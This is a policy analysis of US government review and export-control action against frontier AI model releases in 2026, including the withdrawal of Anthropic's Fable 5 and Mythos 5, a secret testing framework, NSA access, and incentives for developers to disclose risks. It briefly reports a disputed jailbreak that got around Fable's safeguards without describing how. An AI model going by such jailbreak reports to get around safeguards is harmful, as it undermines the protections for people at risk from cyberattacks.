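Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company judged too capable at hacking for general release in April, pushed the White House towards a formal review process. The result was an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). One part told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to set up the clearinghouse for software flaws that became Gold Eagle. Section 3 deals with new models and gives agencies 60 days to design a procedure that works roughly like this:

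1. The agencies build a classified benchmark of hacking ability and choose a threshold.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on crosses the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials. A model that crosses it is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to that model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
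4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as infrastructure operators can use the model for defence before it spreads further.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may come well before a public launch. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The draft's 90 days could have used up the entire lead of a developer 90 days ahead of its closest rival, unless the government's tests ran alongside the company's own.

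The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into computers would fall below the threshold. CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for a new model. This is narrower than a ban on licensing. Officials can't use the order as the source of such a power, but they keep any powers other laws give them, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

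### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 disappear

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. An unnamed official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release. On 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter barring any foreign national from using either model without a licence. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

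The letter was an "is informed" notice, which Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use to tell a single company privately that it now needs an export licence. BIS had used these notices before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

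Whether the law allows this depends on what counts as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A foreign engineer who handles a model's weights probably receives controlled technology, but a customer receives only the model's answers, and BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how Commerce might reply, that customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the human-readable source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation is a weak reason to treat a model's answers as exports.

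The letter also cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but it applied to foreigners from every country. Rozenshtein still finds the legal authority plausible. Export law defines "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers about hacking could qualify. That would justify controlling those answers, but it would justify banning all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters couldn't stop them.

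David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that a partner trusted by both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards, serious enough to make a cyber weapon operable. He said Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the concern. It said the technique it had seen demonstrated had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total helping Anthropic attack Fable's safeguards, and none had found a jailbreak that worked broadly.

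Anthropic's account fits the published details better. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that a cybersecurity researcher who reviewed the findings thought the testers had asked the model the sort of questions defenders normally ask. But a demonstration that finds minor flaws doesn't show how much a skilled attacker could do with the same method, and officials may have had evidence they didn't publish.

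An official also gave Axios a different reason, quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The official said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its own national security systems. If that was the real reason, no fix by Anthropic could have ended the lockdown. It is the better argument for a delay, since defenders sometimes need time. But the government should then have asked how long they needed and applied the same delay to other models with similar abilities. Rozenshtein notes that it reportedly had no plans to do so.

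The Wall Street Journal reported that conversations between Amazon's chief executive and officials had prompted the order (PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026)). Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, told the newspaper that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't disclose those discussions.

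### How access came back

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed listed "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5 again (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). The department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, while Mythos 5 remained limited to a set of American organisations (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Says US Has Lifted Fable 5 AI Model Ban*, 2026). According to Moon (*US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026), Anthropic agreed to proactively look for and address security risks.

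Four weeks after an order disclaimed any preclearance, Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. OpenAI, which was launching GPT-5.6 at about the same time, agreed to a government request to start with a small group of trusted partners, but said that this kind of oversight "should not become the long-term default" (NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026)).

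Most outside commentators thought the episode had damaged trust. Transformer argued that the administration had created a licensing regime without a formal testing process or an agreed threshold. It also found the motive hard to judge, because the Pentagon had been in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, thought the order had created uncertainty in Silicon Valley, angered Europeans and hurt the defenders who had been using the models. These are opinions, and none of the commentators measured a change in what companies share. But European governments and banks had just learned that an American official could cut off a tool they used for defence, even on a Friday evening.

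Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, gave the fullest official explanation at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks and denied that a phone call had led to it. There had been no interagency review, but the rules for these notices don't require one. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler replied that assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of the department.

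That answer matters for every developer with a CAISI agreement. Kessler did not say that CAISI's confidential tests had led to the order, and the public record doesn't establish that they did. Still, a developer's lawyer would now have to assume that a CAISI finding could reach BIS, since both answer to the Commerce Secretary. Another member asked how the government would get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler said companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the route in the June order.

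### The framework that only participants can read

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but it did not disclose the contents or who had seen them, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Staff from Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reportedly took part in talks on how to apply it (CADE's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models*). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies that attended the White House meeting agreed to the arrangement. The four companies probably joined, but the White House had not confirmed who was participating or whether anyone had agreed to submit a model.

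Keeping the benchmark secret is easy to defend, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to fail them, and an attacker could learn which abilities worry the NSA most. It is much harder to see why the procedure should be secret. Without it, a smaller developer can't tell whether its next model will count as a covered frontier model, how long a decision takes, or whether it can appeal. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a freedom-of-information request for the framework's text. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

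Officials told developers in August that the programme would exclude models with publicly available weights. This leaves a gap, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. If such models stay four to six months behind the frontier, as the NCSC's Peter Haigh estimated, a 30-day review of a closed model gives defenders time only until an open model catches up.

### The NSA's larger part

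The June order put the NSA's director in charge of deciding which models qualify. On 27 August the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said it wanted "access to all the models" and was talking to several developers. He didn't say whether any had given the NSA an unreleased model or whether the voluntary arrangement was fully working.

Kosiba wanted the access partly so that the NSA could acquire and use better AI sooner. Executive Gov's *Tim Kosiba* lists several forms it could take, including a service the developer hosts, a copy in an environment the government controls, and use of the model to test the security of classified networks. The choice matters greatly for security, because a hosted service leaves the weights where they are, while a copy on government machines must also be protected. The NSA would also be the developer's customer, its tester and the judge of whether its model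 needs special treatment.

The Super Intelligence Force moved coordination closer to the intelligence agencies, because its leader, Jay Clayton, oversees the NSA as Director of National Intelligence. Geller reported that President Trump announced the force on 4 October. If its 120 days to make recommendations began then, they are due around 1 February 2027.

In early December, some of the NSA's private work with developers became public. OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies saw no immediate threat and said the weaknesses didn't affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The NSA had already urged organisations to move to those standards, sooner than the companies had expected.

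VandeHei adds details that no named person has confirmed. He writes that the developers had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all did. He also writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back" several models, but he does not identify them or explain how.

| | On the record | Without a named source |
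|---|---|---|
| June withdrawal | The Commerce letter, Anthropic's statement, Sacks's account and Kessler's testimony | Amazon's role as the source of the warning; a request to pause the launch beforehand |
| August framework | The June order and the White House's announcement that the framework was complete | The decision to show it only to participating companies, from three people who spoke to Axios |
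| NSA access | Kosiba's wish for access to every model | Closer scrutiny of unreleased models than the public knew; several models rejected or withdrawn |
| Encryption | The joint statement, the NSA's warning and a statement by Clayton | Google's smaller part; the request to pause research; the fear that China could steal the work |

The request to pause, if it happened as described, went further than the June letter because it concerned research inside the companies, before there was a product to release. The case for it was strong, since a short document describing a way to weaken encryption would be far easier to steal than model weights.

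The NSA also has divided interests here, as it does with zero-days, because a weakness that only it knows about helps it break foreign codes. It warned the public quickly in this case, which counts in its favour, but a developer that reports the next weakness can't be sure the agency will do so again.

### The case for a power to stop releases

If a model helps someone attack a hospital or a power grid, most of the harm falls on people other than its developer, as it does when weights are stolen. The developer may therefore release the model earlier than is best for everyone else. A voluntary process can't prevent this when the developer disagrees with the government, because the developer can release the model anyway. According to the unnamed official, Anthropic did so in June.

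Government may also know things that the developer doesn't, for example that a foreign intelligence service is preparing to use a particular kind of software flaw, or that an important network will be unprotected for another month, and it may be unable to tell the company. Anthropic itself said in its reply to the June order that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The disagreement is mostly over how officials should use the power and who should check them.

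### Why a company might stop talking

Anthropic had tested Fable's safeguards with the government for weeks before the June order. Fable was still withdrawn, while GPT-5.5, which according to Anthropic could find the same flaws, stayed on sale. A rival could easily conclude that cooperation offers little protection.

A simple model shows when a profit-seeking developer would report a problem. Let C be the cost to the developer of a halt, h the chance that reporting leads to one, q the chance that officials discover an unreported problem themselves, and F the penalty for having hidden it. Assume that discovery always leads to a halt. Reporting costs hC on average and hiding costs q(C + F), so reporting is cheaper when

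F > C(h/q − 1).

Suppose a model earns $20 million a day and a halt lasts 18 days, from 12 to 30 June. C is then $360 million.

| Chance that a report leads to a halt | Chance of discovery without a report | Penalty above which reporting is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | $1.44 billion |
| 50% | 20% | $540 million |
| 50% | 50% | Any penalty |
| 20% | 20% | Any penalty |

Officials can therefore encourage reports by testing more AI models themselves, by being more lenient with companies that come forward, or by imposing penalties far larger than California's. The June order probably raised developers' estimate of h, and Kessler's remark about BIS's tools was an attempt to make staying away less attractive. The model leaves out the help a company may get in return for reporting, and the employees who would resign or talk to a journalist if their company hid something serious.

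There is some evidence that developers still share sensitive findings with the government. OpenAI and Anthropic told officials about their work on encryption during or after the summer in which the government withdrew one company's models and limited the other's launch. Few discoveries could have been more sensitive. But the companies had unusually strong reasons to be open about encryption. Both rely on it, neither could replace it across the internet alone, and each had reason to fear that someone else would find the same weakness. A developer that finds an intruder on its own network a week before a launch has much less to gain from telling the NSA. Reports that companies decide not to make also leave no public trace, so the encryption talks can't show how many are missing.

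The effect could reach beyond developers. If Amazon did report the jailbreak, its warning helped take a partner's best product off the market. Some testers may now hesitate to go to officials, and some developers may hesitate to give partners early access. In *The Kill Switch*, the newsletter writer scenarica puts a 35% chance on a future in which export controls remain available as a kill switch and developers cut back on voluntary safety disclosure. That figure is one commentator's guess, but developers do have an incentive to disclose less.

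### What other industries did

American aviation separated the two roles after a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain. A crew from another airline had nearly made the same mistake weeks earlier, but the warning hadn't reached TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to confess errors to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976, NASA has received the reports. It removes names before passing on the lessons, and the FAA doesn't use the reports for enforcement unless they concern an accident or a crime. Pilots and other aviation workers have sent in more than two million reports.

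Anonymity would be much harder to arrange for AI. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers, so anyone who follows the industry could tell from a report about a new model's hacking ability which developer made the model. A scheme for AI would instead have to limit what officials may do with a report.

Nuclear power has two separate channels for information about safety problems. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a reactor, but it still learns about problems because operators must report listed events within hours and its inspectors work at the plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators also founded their own institute, which inspects plants in confidence and circulates the lessons. The institute gave some of its reports to the commission on condition that they stayed confidential, and a federal appeals court upheld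 that confidentiality in 1992.

Boeing's 737 MAX shows the risk of relying on candour alone. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about a change to the aircraft's flight-control software. Full disclosure could have led the agency to require expensive simulator training for airline pilots. The software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. The FAA's power over the aircraft gave Boeing's staff a reason to hide the change, and the agency knew too little about the software to detect the deception.

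### Keeping the roles apart

The United States currently combines the roles more than these industries do. The NSA's director decides which models the June order covers, and under the June memorandum the NSA is also supposed to advise developers on protecting their networks. At the Commerce Department, CAISI tests models and BIS can restrict them. Britain's AISI, by contrast, tests models but cannot block them.

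Congress could make CAISI purely an adviser and have another department decide on releases. Developers would find this easy to understand, but CAISI would need staff and computing power it now lacks. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency able to red-team the best models. Two fully independent teams of that quality may not be possible for several years.

A rule on the use of information would need fewer people. The NSA could keep both jobs, but its officials could not use a developer's confidential report as grounds for stopping a release. They would first have to reproduce the problem in a separate test and then persuade a judge or another outside decision-maker. The rule would need an exception for immediate danger to life, because no official could responsibly ignore evidence that a model was about to help with a mass attack. A vague exception would make the rule ineffective,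 so Congress would have to define it before anyone needed it.

Such a rule would be hard to enforce inside one agency. An official who has read a company's confidential report knows where to look, so a "separate" test might only repeat what the company disclosed. Keeping records of who read each report, and letting an inspector from outside the agency check them, would make it riskier for an official to use a report this way. A classified meeting place such as Hersman's proposed fusion centre could hold the reports, if none of its staff also worked on releases.

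It would also help to treat reports about a model's abilities differently from reports about the developer's own security. Outsiders can test a model's abilities directly, so the government can require developers to report them and check the answers, much as the nuclear regulator does. But it usually can't see an intrusion on a developer's network or a suspicion about an employee unless the company reports it. Protection from punishment would therefore do the most good for security reports, by letting a developer ask the NSA for help with a break-in without risking its next launch. These are also the reports that an agency hunting foreign spies most needs.
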